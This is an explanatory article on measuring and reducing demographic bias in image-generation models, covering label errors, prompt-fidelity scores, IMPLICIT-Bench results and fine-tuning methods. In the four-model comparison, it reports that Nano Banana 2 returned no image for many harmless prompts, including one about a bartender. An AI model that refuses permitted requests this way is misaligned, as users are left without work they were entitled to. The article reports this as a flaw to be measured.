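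Pictures of groups also pass more easily because they contain more people. Twenty pictures of three construction workers show 60 people. If each person has a 5% chance of being a woman, independently of the others, about 95% of such sets will contain both genders. This may explain part of the difference between individuals and groups in OpenAI's results, although an even mix in the group pictures would also produce high scores. Pictures of couples need a different count, because who is paired with whom matters as well as the totals.

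Heterogeneity is still useful for finding the worst cases. A prompt that produces 20 men out of 20 is almost certainly skewed, and a developer can start with a list of such prompts.

### The choice of prompts can reverse the result

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reported that the model tended by default to draw people who looked white, female and youthful. In an early trial, most of the pictures of people that users generated showed young white women. OpenAI's 2025 test of the same model, eighteen months later, found almost the opposite gender default, with men making up 86% of individuals.

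Both results could be correct because they describe different sets of pictures. The 2023 finding drew on requests from real users, some of whom may have asked for women, while the 2025 test used prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they left out such details. After the early trial, OpenAI also adjusted how ChatGPT rewrote users' prompts so that they described a wider range of people. The two analyses may also have counted people differently, since the 2023 analysis counted a picture with several people only once for each attribute.

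OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much each of these differences contributed, but the choice of prompts alone could be enough. For example, a model might draw women in 90% of fashion portraits and 10% of pictures of people at work. It would appear to draw 74% women if 80% of the test prompts were for fashion portraits and the rest were for people at work, and 26% if those shares were reversed.

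*INFELM* (2025), a framework for testing image models for bias, gave a third result for DALL-E 3. The model had the best gender balance of those compared, but its skin tones were still polarised. Openjourney v4, a further-trained version of Stable Diffusion, did best on skin tone but had a relatively high gender bias.

All three sources report that DALL-E 3's skin tones or racial mix were skewed, and they differ only on gender. That fits the entropy figures, where gender varied from prompt to prompt much more than race did. An overall gender share therefore means little without the list of prompts. OpenAI gave only a few examples of its 2025 prompts and no per-prompt results, so a reader can't tell which jobs or moods produced only men.

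The most relevant prompts for a developer are the ones its own users type, but testing every model on the same fixed list shows whether a new version has improved. It makes sense to use both and report the results separately.

### Mistakes in the labels

Most large tests rely on automatic classifiers, whose mistakes can be larger than the differences under study. *DebiasPI* (2025), which presents a method for controlling the mix of people in DALL-E 3's pictures, tested two age classifiers on the same images. Both found that the most common age group was 34 to 64 and that very few people were over 65. But one classifier put nearly everyone else, roughly 40% of the total, between 19 and 34, while the other put them under 19.

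Classifiers can also make more errors on some groups than on others. Balestrio recounts the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit, in which commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on photos of lighter-skinned men but wrong for more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The companies reduced the gap after the audit became public. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024) reported only small differences in accuracy between groups when an automatic system labelled generated images, except that Black men and Black women were hard to tell apart. If a classifier mistakes some Black women for men, a developer may try to correct a shortage of Black women that exists only in the labels.

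Small classifier error rates distort the counts of rare groups most. Suppose a model draws 2 women and 98 men, and the classifier mislabels 5% of the women as men and 5% of the men as women. It would count about 7 women, of whom about 5 would be men. If the true number of women doubled to 4, the count would rise only to about 9.

The same errors can make a uniform prompt look varied. If all 20 pictures show men and the classifier has a 5% chance of mislabeling each one, there is a 64% chance that it will label at least one as a woman. OpenAI didn't publish an error rate for its demographic labels, so some of the prompts it counted as heterogeneous may have produced uniform pictures.

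Software can measure skin colour directly, unlike race, but a sunset or a warm lamp changes the colour of the skin in a picture without changing who the person is meant to be. The research that Balestrio reviews shows that lighting, camera and background can shift a person by more than one shade on the Monk scale, a common standard with ten shades. Balestrio reduced the problem by correcting each picture's colours against its background and measuring only the skin on the face, though makeup can still affect the result.

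Skin-tone labels vary as well. OpenAI classed 90% of the people DALL-E 3 generated as light-skinned. But *DebiasPI* found that DALL-E 3 never produced any of the four palest Monk shades, even when pushed strongly towards light skin. A study that defined "light" as the three palest shades would have found no light-skinned people in those pictures. The percentages from the two tests can't be compared, because the tests used different prompts and OpenAI didn't publish where its "light" band ends.

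To check for these problems, a developer can have several people label a random sample, then report how often their labels differ from the classifier's for each group. The labellers also need an "unclear" option.

### People the categories leave out

OpenAI counted people as male or female and sorted them into seven racial groups. Those groups leave out, for example, people of mixed race, Indigenous Australians and Pacific Islanders. If a model stopped drawing any of these people, its scores might not change.

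Adding a category doesn't always solve this. Non-binary people don't share a particular look, so a "non-binary" label based on appearance would have to rely on a stereotype, such as short hair and androgynous clothes. A developer can measure how many people in the pictures look masculine, feminine or ambiguous, but not how many are non-binary. It can also test how the model responds when a user asks for a non-binary person.

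Disability is similarly hard to measure because many disabilities aren't visible. In its 2023 system card, OpenAI noted that DALL-E 3 often showed blindness and deafness by covering people's eyes or ears. A test that counted covered eyes would record those pictures as good representation of blind people, even though the covering is itself a stereotype.

### Who does what in the picture

A model can show each group in accurate proportions and still stereotype the roles people play. If its hospital pictures always show a man treating a woman, a count by gender will still show equal numbers of men and women.

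In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used seven models to generate 4,200 pictures of six kinds of emergency, including an apartment fire, a car accident and a fall on a subway platform. Some prompts left out all demographic details, and others specified one. The researchers labelled the person in danger and the nearest bystander in each picture.

When the prompt gave no details, 86% of the people in danger looked male, compared with 69% of the bystanders. Women therefore made up a smaller share of the people in danger than of the bystanders, contrary to the stereotype of women as helpless. Older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of bystanders. People with dark skin made up 5% of those in danger and 6% of bystanders.

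To summarise the skew, the researchers measured how far each share was from an equal split, then averaged the gaps:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{|s_1 - 1/n| + |s_2 - 1/n| + \dots + |s_n - 1/n|}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of groups and *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are their shares. The researchers call the result the Demographic Bias Score. For the people in danger, the gender shares were about 0.857 and 0.143. Each is 0.357 away from 0.5, so the score is 0.357. The average score over both roles and over gender, age and skin tone was 0.22 for emergencies and 0.14 for comparable scenes without an emergency. A model that looks fairly balanced in everyday scenes may therefore be more skewed when it depicts emergencies.

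The score's target is an equal split between groups, which is debatable. Under this target, a third of the people on a subway platform should be old, and if most drowning victims in a country are men, a model scores worse for showing mostly men. A developer with another target can replace 1/*n* with the intended share for each group.

Tang and colleagues then specified the bystander's gender, age or skin tone, and recorded whether that person helped. Calling for assistance or reaching towards the victim counted as helping, but looking worried didn't. Men helped in 61.5% of the pictures and women in 55.6%. Of the three age groups, older people helped most often according to the paper's table, at 64.9%, but middle-aged people did according to its text.

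The models behind these averages differed widely. GPT Image 1.5 showed men and women helping at almost the same rate. ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 had by far the largest gender gap. By the paper's formula, its score means one gender helped about 2.6 times as often as the other. Naming a gender in the prompt settles who appears, but what that person does still depends on the model.

Three vision-language models, which can interpret both images and text, labelled every picture, and a majority vote decided the label when they differed. Four people checked 400 pictures and agreed with the action labels 88% of the time on average. Agreement on posture differed by about nine percentage points between pictures of men and pictures of women, so small gender gaps in posture could come from the labelling. The published check covers only actions, so it does not show how accurate the labels for gender, age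 and skin tone were.

A few pictures were impossible to label properly because they had no clear bystander or the bystander also seemed to be in danger. Measuring roles takes more judgment than counting faces, and it works best for scenes with a clear structure, such as doctor and patient or teacher and pupil. Other benchmarks use a VLM judge to produce an overall stereotype score, which is quicker but doesn't separate who appears from what they do.

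### What developers publish now

In its 2025 results, OpenAI said it would work on raising the gender entropy and heterogeneity of its pictures and use these figures to measure progress. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, report no demographic tests.

Both documents concentrate on prompts designed to produce pictures that break OpenAI's rules. The September card gives separate results for areas such as sexual content, hate and self-harm. Those tests evaluate one picture at a time, so they can't detect a skew in who appears by default. OpenAI may still run demographic tests internally, but the public can't see whether the newer models have improved on the 2025 figures.

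Google also used to publish more about who appears in its models' pictures. Google's *Imagen 3* (2024) included figures for the perceived gender, age and skin tone of the people shown, and compared them with Imagen 2's. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) list detailed scores for picture quality, editing and infographics, but give no figures for who appears. Neither card covers Nano Banana 2.1, a newer model with its own card from October 2026.

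Amazon has published some of the most balanced gender figures. The AWS service card *Amazon Nova Canvas* (2025) reports 52% female and 48% male faces for a set of prompts about retail products that didn't mention gender, and a gender disparity below 5% for each of 14 occupations, including CEO, judge and cashier. The occupation result is stronger evidence of balance, because a 52–48 split across a whole set of prompts could come from some prompts that give only women and others that give only men.

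The card leaves out details needed to check these results, such as the number of pictures and what "disparity" means. It has no figures for race or skin tone. AWS says it aims for diverse results without a set distribution, because users want different things. Its example is "basketball players", where one user might expect a team of similar people and another a mixture. AWS's *Nova Canvas* page lists 30 September 2026 as the model's end-of-life date.

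Outside researchers with access to a model can generate pictures and count the people in them, but they usually can't see what happens between the user's prompt and the finished picture. If the share of women rises after an update, they can measure the increase without knowing whether the company retrained the image model or only changed how it rewrites prompts.

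## Measuring whether the image follows the prompt

A developer can reach a target demographic mix and still get pictures that don't show what users asked for. Suppose half of a model's nurses are now men, which meets the target, but some of those men wear business suits and sit in an office, so they don't look like nurses. The developer therefore also has to measure prompt fidelity, which is how closely a picture matches the user's own prompt.

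An image follows a neutral prompt if it matches what the prompt specifies, such as the job and the setting, regardless of the demographic attribute left open. An explicit prompt also specifies that attribute, so a picture of a man fails "a woman mover" even if the boxes and the van are convincing. Some widely used scores are only slightly lower for images with this error.

### CLIP similarity

Many studies measure fidelity with CLIP, the model that Bianchi and colleagues used to sort faces by race. CLIP turns the picture into one list of numbers, *v*, and the prompt into another, *c*. Their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) gives the formula for the usual version, CLIPScore:

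$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5 \times \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

The factor of 2.5 only makes the numbers easier to read. *CLIPScore* (2021), which introduced the measure, warned that larger versions of CLIP could produce a different spread of similarities, so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

In practice the scores fall in a narrow band. *DebFilter* (Lee and Kim, 2026), which presents a method for changing the gender or age of the people a model draws, reports average scores for eight occupations, all between 26 and 32. These appear to be cosines multiplied by 100. According to *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image-Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the band is narrow because CLIP's training rewards ranking matches correctly rather than scoring them on an absolute scale. As a result, the score can fail to show that a picture fits only part of a long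 prompt.

CLIPScore can miss errors in gender. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, paired about 92,000 photos with two captions each, one of which gave the wrong gender. For one photo, CLIPScore gave the wrong caption 0.75 and the right one 0.72. For about 55% of the professions, activities and objects they tested, it was significantly better at choosing the right caption for one gender than for the other. It did better with men for "miner" and with women for "makeup artist", so it was less reliable for people who went against the stereotype. When the researchers trained a captioning model to raise its CLIPScore, the model's gender errors rose from 6.3% to 6.8%.

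CLIP can recognise gender when that is all it has to classify. *EquiSteer* (2026) reported that CLIP's gender labels agreed with GPT-4o's on at least 98% of generated images, but that CLIP often mistook white people for Latino or Asian and missed about half of the young people. A score for the whole prompt combines gender with the job, the setting and the style.

The score also depends on which text the picture is compared with. Lee and Kim's average score was 28.65 before they applied their method and 28.76 afterwards, which they took as evidence that the pictures still matched the prompts. But when their method changed a man to a woman, they scored the new picture against an explicit prompt such as "A female sheriff", although the original prompt was neutral. They also found that pictures that still showed men scored higher against the neutral prompt than against an explicit one. CLIP may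 therefore associate "sheriff" with men. If so, the pictures of women could have scored lower against the neutral prompt even if nothing was wrong with them.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) scores every picture against one neutral template, "Photo portrait of a {profession}, a person". This keeps the text constant but leaves CLIP's own associations in the score. The study also compares each picture with the one the unmodified model generated from the same starting noise. This comparison can show whether the rest of the scene stayed the same, but its score can also fall when the method successfully changes the person.

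### Asking a VLM judge about the details

A vision-language model can check a prompt one detail at a time. *TIFA* (2023) turns the prompt into *N* multiple-choice questions with known answers, has a model answer them by looking at the picture, and reports the share it gets right:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{answers that match the prompt}}{N}$$

For "a woman mover carrying a box upstairs", the questions might be whether there is a mover, whether the mover is a woman, whether she has a box and whether there are stairs. A picture that showed a man but matched the rest of the prompt would score 75%, the same as one that left out only the stairs. A developer who wants to know whether the model follows demographic requests should report the result for the gender question separately.

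Image models can get most individual details right and still get at least one wrong in most prompts. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image models on prompts with three to ten details each. By human judgment, the best score for individual details was 85.3%, but no model got every detail right for more than 35.8% of the prompts.

A simpler method, VQAScore, uses one question about the whole prompt. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024) define it in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* as the probability that a model answers "Yes" to "Does this figure show [prompt]?" They argue that splitting a prompt into separate questions can lose track of who is doing what. For a prompt about one person talking happily on the phone while another sits angrily, an existing method produced the question "is the someone happy?", which doesn't make clear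 who is meant. CLIP can also confuse "the horse is eating the grass" with "the grass is eating the horse".

On the GenEval 2 prompts, however, Kamath and colleagues found that their own version of question-splitting worked slightly better. It ranked a correct picture above an incorrect one 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. Those prompts follow fixed templates, which makes them easier to split than ordinary sentences.

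Automatic checks can also become outdated. The original GenEval benchmark uses CLIP and an object detector to check objects, colours, counts and positions. Kamath and colleagues collected 23,226 human judgments of pictures generated from its prompts. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the automatic score was within three percentage points of the human one. For the much newer Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%.

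Newer VLM judges can be accurate when the question is concrete. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reported that its judge agreed with people on 95.3% of pass-or-fail decisions. On 117 harder questions, agreement was 68.4% when the judge answered directly and 91.5% when it first had to ground its answer in evidence from the picture.

### Human ratings

Researchers usually check automatic scores against human ratings, but how useful those ratings are depends on how the question is worded. For the original GenEval pictures, Kamath and colleagues asked three people whether each picture matched the prompt and, separately, whether the objects were well formed. Separating the questions helped the raters avoid marking a picture as inaccurate because it was ugly. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

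Raters agree less when the question calls for interpretation. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people to compare how strongly two pictures expressed a value, and two raters agreed only 54% of the time. The VLM judges agreed with each other 74% of the time but much less with the people, so two judges that agree may share the same mistake. The VLMs and the people differed mainly over ties. In 60 comparisons, the human majority called the pictures about equal 30 times, and the VLM majority only five times. When the human majority preferred one picture, the VLM majority chose the same one in 22 of 30 cases.

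### Which version of the prompt to check

When a product rewrites prompts, a judge can compare the image with either the user's prompt or the rewritten one. Suppose a user types "an elderly woman fixing a car" and the rewriter returns "a smiling woman in overalls fixing a vintage car in a sunlit garage". An image of a young woman could match the rewritten prompt perfectly but not the user's, because the rewriter dropped "elderly". A score based on the rewritten prompt would not reflect that mistake.

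*Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which presents an image generator, reports that many prompt rewriters add unnecessary or invented details that drift from the user's intention. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) describes a way to catch such errors by generating an image from the rewritten prompt and having a judge check it against the original prompt.

Checking the image against the original prompt also shows when rewriting helps. In *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026) used a vision-language model to count how many of each prompt's requirements the image met. For prompts whose content the model had to infer, for example from an idiom, rewriting raised the share of requirements met from 37.7% to 50.8%.

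A prompt rewriter that turns "a doctor" into "a Black woman doctor" adds detail without contradicting the user. Developers need to score the image against both prompts. The score against the longer prompt measures whether the mitigation worked, and the score against "a doctor" measures whether the image follows the user's prompt.

### Testing both sides of a stereotype

A more direct measure is the success rate on explicit prompts, the share of pictures that show the attribute the user named. An average over all explicit prompts can hide a difference between them, because a model may succeed every time on "a man mover" but rarely on "a woman mover". *IMPLICIT-Bench*, by Dai and colleagues, tests both requests in the same scene, along with the neutral prompt.

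The benchmark has 1,831 scenes with three prompts each. For one scene, the neutral prompt is "A person dribbling a basketball on an outdoor court", the stereotype prompt asks for a Black person and the counter-stereotype prompt asks for a white person. The stereotypes come from StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of sentence pairs that people wrote to test language models. The language model GPT-5.4-mini turned the pairs into 4,705 candidate scenes and wrote the prompts.

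The researchers wanted scenes with a stereotyped default, so they generated three pictures per prompt with Qwen-Image, an open image model. Two VLM judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4, rated how stereotypical each picture was from 0 to 5. The researchers then calculated which explicit picture the neutral one was closer to:

$$\Delta = |s_n - s_a| - |s_n - s_s|$$

Here *s*ₙ, *s*ₛ and *s*ₐ are the scores of the neutral, stereotype and counter-stereotype pictures. If they are 4, 5 and 1, then Δ is 3 − 1 = 2, and the neutral picture is closer to the stereotype. The researchers kept a scene if either judge gave it a positive average Δ over the three sets of pictures.

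Some of these leans could have been due to chance. When the researchers generated new pictures for 300 kept and 300 rejected scenes, 61.2% of the kept scenes leaned towards the stereotype, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. The selection therefore found real defaults, but it also included many scenes where the lean didn't reappear in the new pictures.

Twelve student volunteers checked 100 of the scenes. In 75.9% of their answers they said the association was a real stereotype, in 7.3% they said it wasn't, and in the rest they were unsure. They also scored the pictures without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Their scores averaged 3.78 for the stereotype pictures, 3.17 for the neutral ones and 1.60 for the counter-stereotype ones, and correlated with the two judges' scores at 0.76 and 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

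The VLM judges sometimes based their scores on objects rather than people. For a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies, both judges gave a stereotype score of 4, while the volunteers averaged 0.42. For the main results, the researchers used a stricter question that didn't reveal the prompt and asked whether the picture showed, for example, a Black person, a white person or neither. The volunteers didn't answer this question, so the success rates below depend entirely on the VLM judges.

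### How often explicit requests succeed

These are Qwen3-VL's answers for the Qwen-Image pictures:

| Prompt | Picture shows the stereotype | Picture shows the opposite | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 52% | 5% | 42% |
| Stereotype | 72% | 3% | 25% |
| Counter-stereotype | 17% | 48% | 35% |

Requests succeeded 72% of the time when they agreed with the stereotype and 48% of the time when they contradicted it. A second judge, GPT-5.4, answered "neither" more often and gave lower rates of 54% and 41%. The two judges agreed on 77% of the neutral pictures and almost never chose opposite attributes.

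The judges often answered "neither" partly because many of the attributes are hard to see. Besides gender and race, the scenes test attributes such as whether a chess player is smart or dumb. For disability, nationality, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation, the judges could rarely identify either side of the contrast, so a low stereotype rate in those categories doesn't show that the model avoided the stereotype.

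The results differed greatly depending on how strongly the model defaulted to the stereotype. The next table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral pictures showed the stereotype. It also includes the same test on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which was not used to select the scenes.

| Model | Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Stereotype requests that succeeded | Counter-stereotype requests that succeeded | Counter-stereotype requests that produced the stereotype |
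|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | None | 38% | 39% | 3% |
| Qwen-Image | One or two | 81% | 53% | 12% |
| Qwen-Image | All three | 97% | 54% | 31% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | None | 27% | 27% | 4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | One or two | 77% | 37% | 23% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | All three | 96% | 38% | 48% |

The 97% is unsurprising, since a model that already draws men for "a mover" should also draw one for "a man mover". The counter-stereotype requests are more informative. Their success rate didn't fall as the default grew stronger, but the failures changed. Most failed pictures showed neither attribute when there was no default, but many showed the attribute the user had asked to avoid when the default was strongest. For "a woman mover helping with relocation", Qwen-Image drew a man in every picture the researchers sampled.

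Differences in visibility can't easily explain this pattern. Among the Qwen-Image pictures where the judge could see one of the two attributes, about 7% of those made from counter-stereotype prompts showed the stereotype when there was no default, and about 37% did when the default was strongest. For Stable Diffusion 3, the figures are about 13% and 56%, so the stereotyped attribute appeared more often than the requested one when the default was strongest.

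### Neutral prompts on four models

Dai and colleagues also gave the neutral prompts to two newer commercial models. They used Qwen3-VL to score the pictures for stereotypes and to check whether each one matched its neutral prompt.

| Model | Pictures returned | Average stereotype score (0–5) | Pictures that matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 100% | 3.22 | 77.9% |
| Qwen-Image | 100% | 3.39 | 87.5% |
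| GPT Image 2 | 99.7% | 3.49 | 99.6% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 78.8% | 3.16 | 98.2% |

GPT Image 2 matched the prompts best and also had the highest stereotype score. Both can be true because an image of either a man or a woman satisfies the prompt "a mover". A near-perfect fidelity score on neutral prompts therefore gives no information about who the model depicts by default.

Nano Banana 2's 98.2% rate counts only the images it returned. It returned none for 44% of the race requests, 30% of the religion requests and 19% of the profession requests, including a harmless one about a bartender taking an order. If missing images counted as failures, its rate would fall to about 77%, slightly below Stable Diffusion 3's.

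The missing pictures also make the stereotype scores harder to compare, because each model's average covers different prompts. On 297 scenes for which every model returned at least one picture, Nano Banana 2 still had the lowest score, at 2.87, and GPT Image 2 the highest, at 3.29. The researchers didn't test explicit requests on either commercial model, so the results don't show whether either would draw the woman mover.

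### Can less bias mean better prompt following?

Reducing stereotypes can conflict with following the prompt, as the Gemini pictures showed, but it can also help. When a user asks for a woman mover and gets a man, the model has both repeated a stereotype and failed to follow the prompt. If a developer could weaken the model's default of drawing movers as men without damaging anything else, that user might get the right picture more often.

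It is less clear how common such failures are, because the researchers chose scenes that already had a stereotyped default. On 300 rejected scenes, almost none of which had such a default, stereotype requests succeeded 45% of the time and counter-stereotype requests 54%. The gap between 72% and 48% therefore applies to prompts that evoke a stereotype, not to prompts in general. The source sentences are also in English and mostly reflect stereotypes in the United States, so the benchmark could miss a model's strong defaults about groups in India or Brazil.

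The results are also correlational, so they don't prove that the default causes the failures. If the training data contained very few women movers, the model could both draw men by default and be bad at drawing women movers on request. Making it draw men less often wouldn't necessarily improve its drawings of women movers. A better test would weaken a model's default and then repeat the explicit requests. The benchmark's mitigation experiment used only neutral prompts, so it doesn't test this.

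Comparing models gives some evidence in the other direction. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) tested eight image models and found that those using a language model to interpret the prompt matched prompts better but also had more skewed demographics. Naming one attribute could increase the skew in others. For example, the prompt "A female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. The paper's measures of prompt-following, CLIP similarity and GenEval, don't separate requests that contradict a stereotype from those that agree with it.

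The two studies are compatible. A more capable model can follow most prompts better than an older one and still have strong defaults, as GPT Image 2 does. Requests that go against those defaults can still fail more often than the model's other requests.

This affects mitigations too, because a prompt rewriter that adds "woman" to half of the requests for a mover is making counter-stereotype requests. If the image model followed them 54% of the time, as Qwen-Image did where its defaults were strongest, the 50 rewritten prompts in every 100 would produce only about 27 images of women.

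## Changing the training data and the model's weights

A developer who controls training can change the model's default instead of rewriting prompts, so that the plain prompt "a mover" produces women more often. The developer can also make the default worse by accident, for example while cleaning the training data.

### How a safety filter removed women

Before releasing DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and removed those images from the training data. It set the classifiers to catch nearly all such images, even if they also caught harmless ones. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images were harmless.

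To check for side effects of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on all the data and the other on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first generated more men than women, while the second generated almost only men.

The cause appeared to be uneven filtering, which had cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14% but that of "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

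OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cat photos and 75% of the dog photos from a dataset with equal numbers of each. This leaves twice as many cats as dogs, so a model trained on the remaining photos would probably draw more cats. Doubling the training loss for each dog photo has the same effect as showing it twice, and restores the balance.

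Real training images don't fall into two neat groups, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. It learned from equal numbers of images from each. Its guess gives the weight:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{image})}$$

If the classifier gives an image a 0.8 probability of being from the unfiltered collection, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Images like it make up four times as large a share of the unfiltered data as of the filtered data, so each one that remains counts four times. In the cats and dogs example, a classifier that recognised only the species would give dogs a weight of 1.5 and cats 0.75, again a ratio of two to one.

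This classifier has to be fairly weak. If it learned the filters' exact rules, it would give every remaining image the same weight, and the weighting would have no effect. OpenAI used a simple linear model on top of a small version of CLIP, which could recognise broad kinds of image but could not predict exactly which ones the filters would remove.

After further training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the prompts where OpenAI had noticed the bias. In the weighted data, the words "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequencies.

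However, the unfiltered model also generated more male CEOs than female ones. This kind of reweighting corrects the skew the filter added but leaves the original skew in place. It also can't restore lost variety. If a filter removes most photos of women at the beach, reweighting only makes the model train on the remaining few more often.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad training-data filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against drawing women, though it didn't say by how much. An early version still sometimes sexualised women in harmless scenes, so a model trained this way still needs other safeguards.

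### Fine-tuning on balanced images

A developer can also fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Esposito, Atighehchian and colleagues at the AI company Runway did this with synthetic images in *Mitigating stereotypical biases in text to image generative systems* (2023). They wrote prompts that explicitly combined ethnicities, genders, professions and age groups, generated images from them, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL on those images.

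Their fairness measure, disparate impact, compares how often a model draws a group with how often it draws the group it defaults to. It improved by 97.7% for gender and 150% for skin tone. These are relative gains, so a model that started with one woman for every ten men would end with about two for every ten. A balanced mix of skin tones in the training images also worked better than an unbalanced one.

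Synthetic images can show any combination of attributes, but they can also carry over the faults of the model that made them. If that model draws a man for "a woman mover" and no one removes the picture, a model trained on it learns the same mistake.

### Training towards a chosen mix

In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained the model on its own output instead. For gender, the model generates 24 pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. If 20 faces look male and the target is an even split, about eight of them need to change. The method favours those that need the smallest change, such as faces the classifier rates only slightly more male than female. Training pushes those pictures towards "female" and keeps the others as they are.

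The full training loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{img}} L_{\text{img}} + \lambda_{\text{face}} L_{\text{face}}$$

The first part measures how far the faces are from their assigned groups. The second penalises differences from the picture the original model makes from the same starting noise, and the third penalises faces that don't resemble real ones. In the gender experiment, the second penalty was 25 times weaker for a face that had to change than for a picture that already fitted the target. The model could therefore alter the face while keeping most of the scene.

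This training was difficult because each denoising step builds on the one before, so a small change to the weights affects the final picture through a long chain of steps. Calculating these effects exactly produced huge, erratic values, and a test run made no progress in 1,000 rounds. Training succeeded once the researchers ignored each step's indirect effects on later steps.

The main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 1,000 occupations for training and 50 others for testing. The researchers fine-tuned only the text encoder, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They measured bias as the gap between two groups' shares of the generated images, averaged over all pairs of groups.

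The gender gap fell from 0.67 to 0.23, which means that the more common gender's share of an occupation's pictures fell, on average, from about 84% to 62%. Part of the remaining gap is chance, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with the test's 60 pictures per prompt. A separate version trained on race cut the gap between four racial groups from 0.42, close to the maximum of 0.5, to 0.12. The average CLIP similarity between picture and prompt stayed at 0.39 in both cases.

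Attributes outside the target could get worse. The version trained only on race had a gender gap of 0.74, larger than the original model's. Training on both attributes reduced the gaps to 0.16 for gender and 0.09 for race, but the share of people who looked about 40 or older fell from 20% to 15%. With a 25% target added for that age group, the model reached 24.8%. Developers can therefore target an uneven mix, but they have to keep measuring the attributes they didn't set a target for.

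The fine-tuned model also did better on an outside test, *BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), scoring 92.3 out of 100, up from 86.6 for the original. The score measures how closely the people in a model's pictures match world population figures and US workforce data. The fine-tuning had targeted equal shares instead, so a perfect score was not the goal.

The correction worked less well on prompts that didn't follow the training template. On 40 captions from the web, such as "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep", Shen and colleagues found that the gender gap fell from 0.60 to 0.32 and the race gap only from 0.39 to 0.30.

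The researchers also tried training the U-Net, the network that removes the noise. This gave almost the same gender score as training the text encoder, but it could damage skin texture and sometimes produced faces that the classifier assigned to one gender and the lead author saw as the other. The model had partly learned to produce faces that the classifier mislabeled, so its low bias score overstated the real change. They recommended training the text encoder or a short learned prefix to the prompt instead.

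### Lighter changes to the text embedding

Each of the main versions took about 48 hours to train on eight A100 graphics processors. Two later methods need much less computation because they don't have to trace the effect of each change through the whole generation process.

*Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the entire model unchanged and inserts a small network after the text encoder. If the embedding of "a doctor" is closer to "a male doctor" than to "a female doctor", the network learns to move it until the two distances are about equal. Its fairness loss measures how unequal they are:

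$$L_{\text{fair}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{j \in A}\big(d(v, v_j) - \bar{d}\big)^2}$$

Here *A* is the set of groups, *v* is the adjusted embedding of the neutral prompt, *v*ⱼ is the adjusted embedding of the prompt that names group *j*, and *d̄* is the average distance. If the distances are 4 and 6, the loss is 1, and if both are 5, it is 0. A second loss keeps every embedding close to its original position so that words such as "doctor" keep their meaning.

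Training on 150 occupations took 50 minutes on a single V100, an older graphics processor. The gender score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 improved from 0.447 to 0.363. By the paper's formula, this means the more common gender's average share fell modestly, from about 95% to 86%. The race score fell from 0.465 to 0.211, but the size of that improvement is uncertain because the starting score is above 0.433, the formula's maximum for the four racial groups the paper lists.

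Fair Mapping also made pictures match their prompts less well. The average CLIP similarity for occupations fell from 0.232 to 0.202 with the gender version and 0.220 with the race version. Human ratings of how well the pictures matched their prompts fell from 3.68 to 3.08 and 3.37, respectively. The same people rated the pictures' fidelity slightly higher, so judging the pictures by their fidelity alone could miss the loss.

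*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also equalises distances, but it measures them from the neutral prompt to pictures instead of to other prompts. The model generates pictures for "male doctor" and "female doctor", and CLIP is used to compute the average embedding of each set. Training then adjusts the text encoder, again with LoRA, to place "doctor" equally far from both averages. Han and colleagues prove that equal distances lead to equal shares of each group, but the proof assumes that a group's probability depends only on its distance from the prompt.

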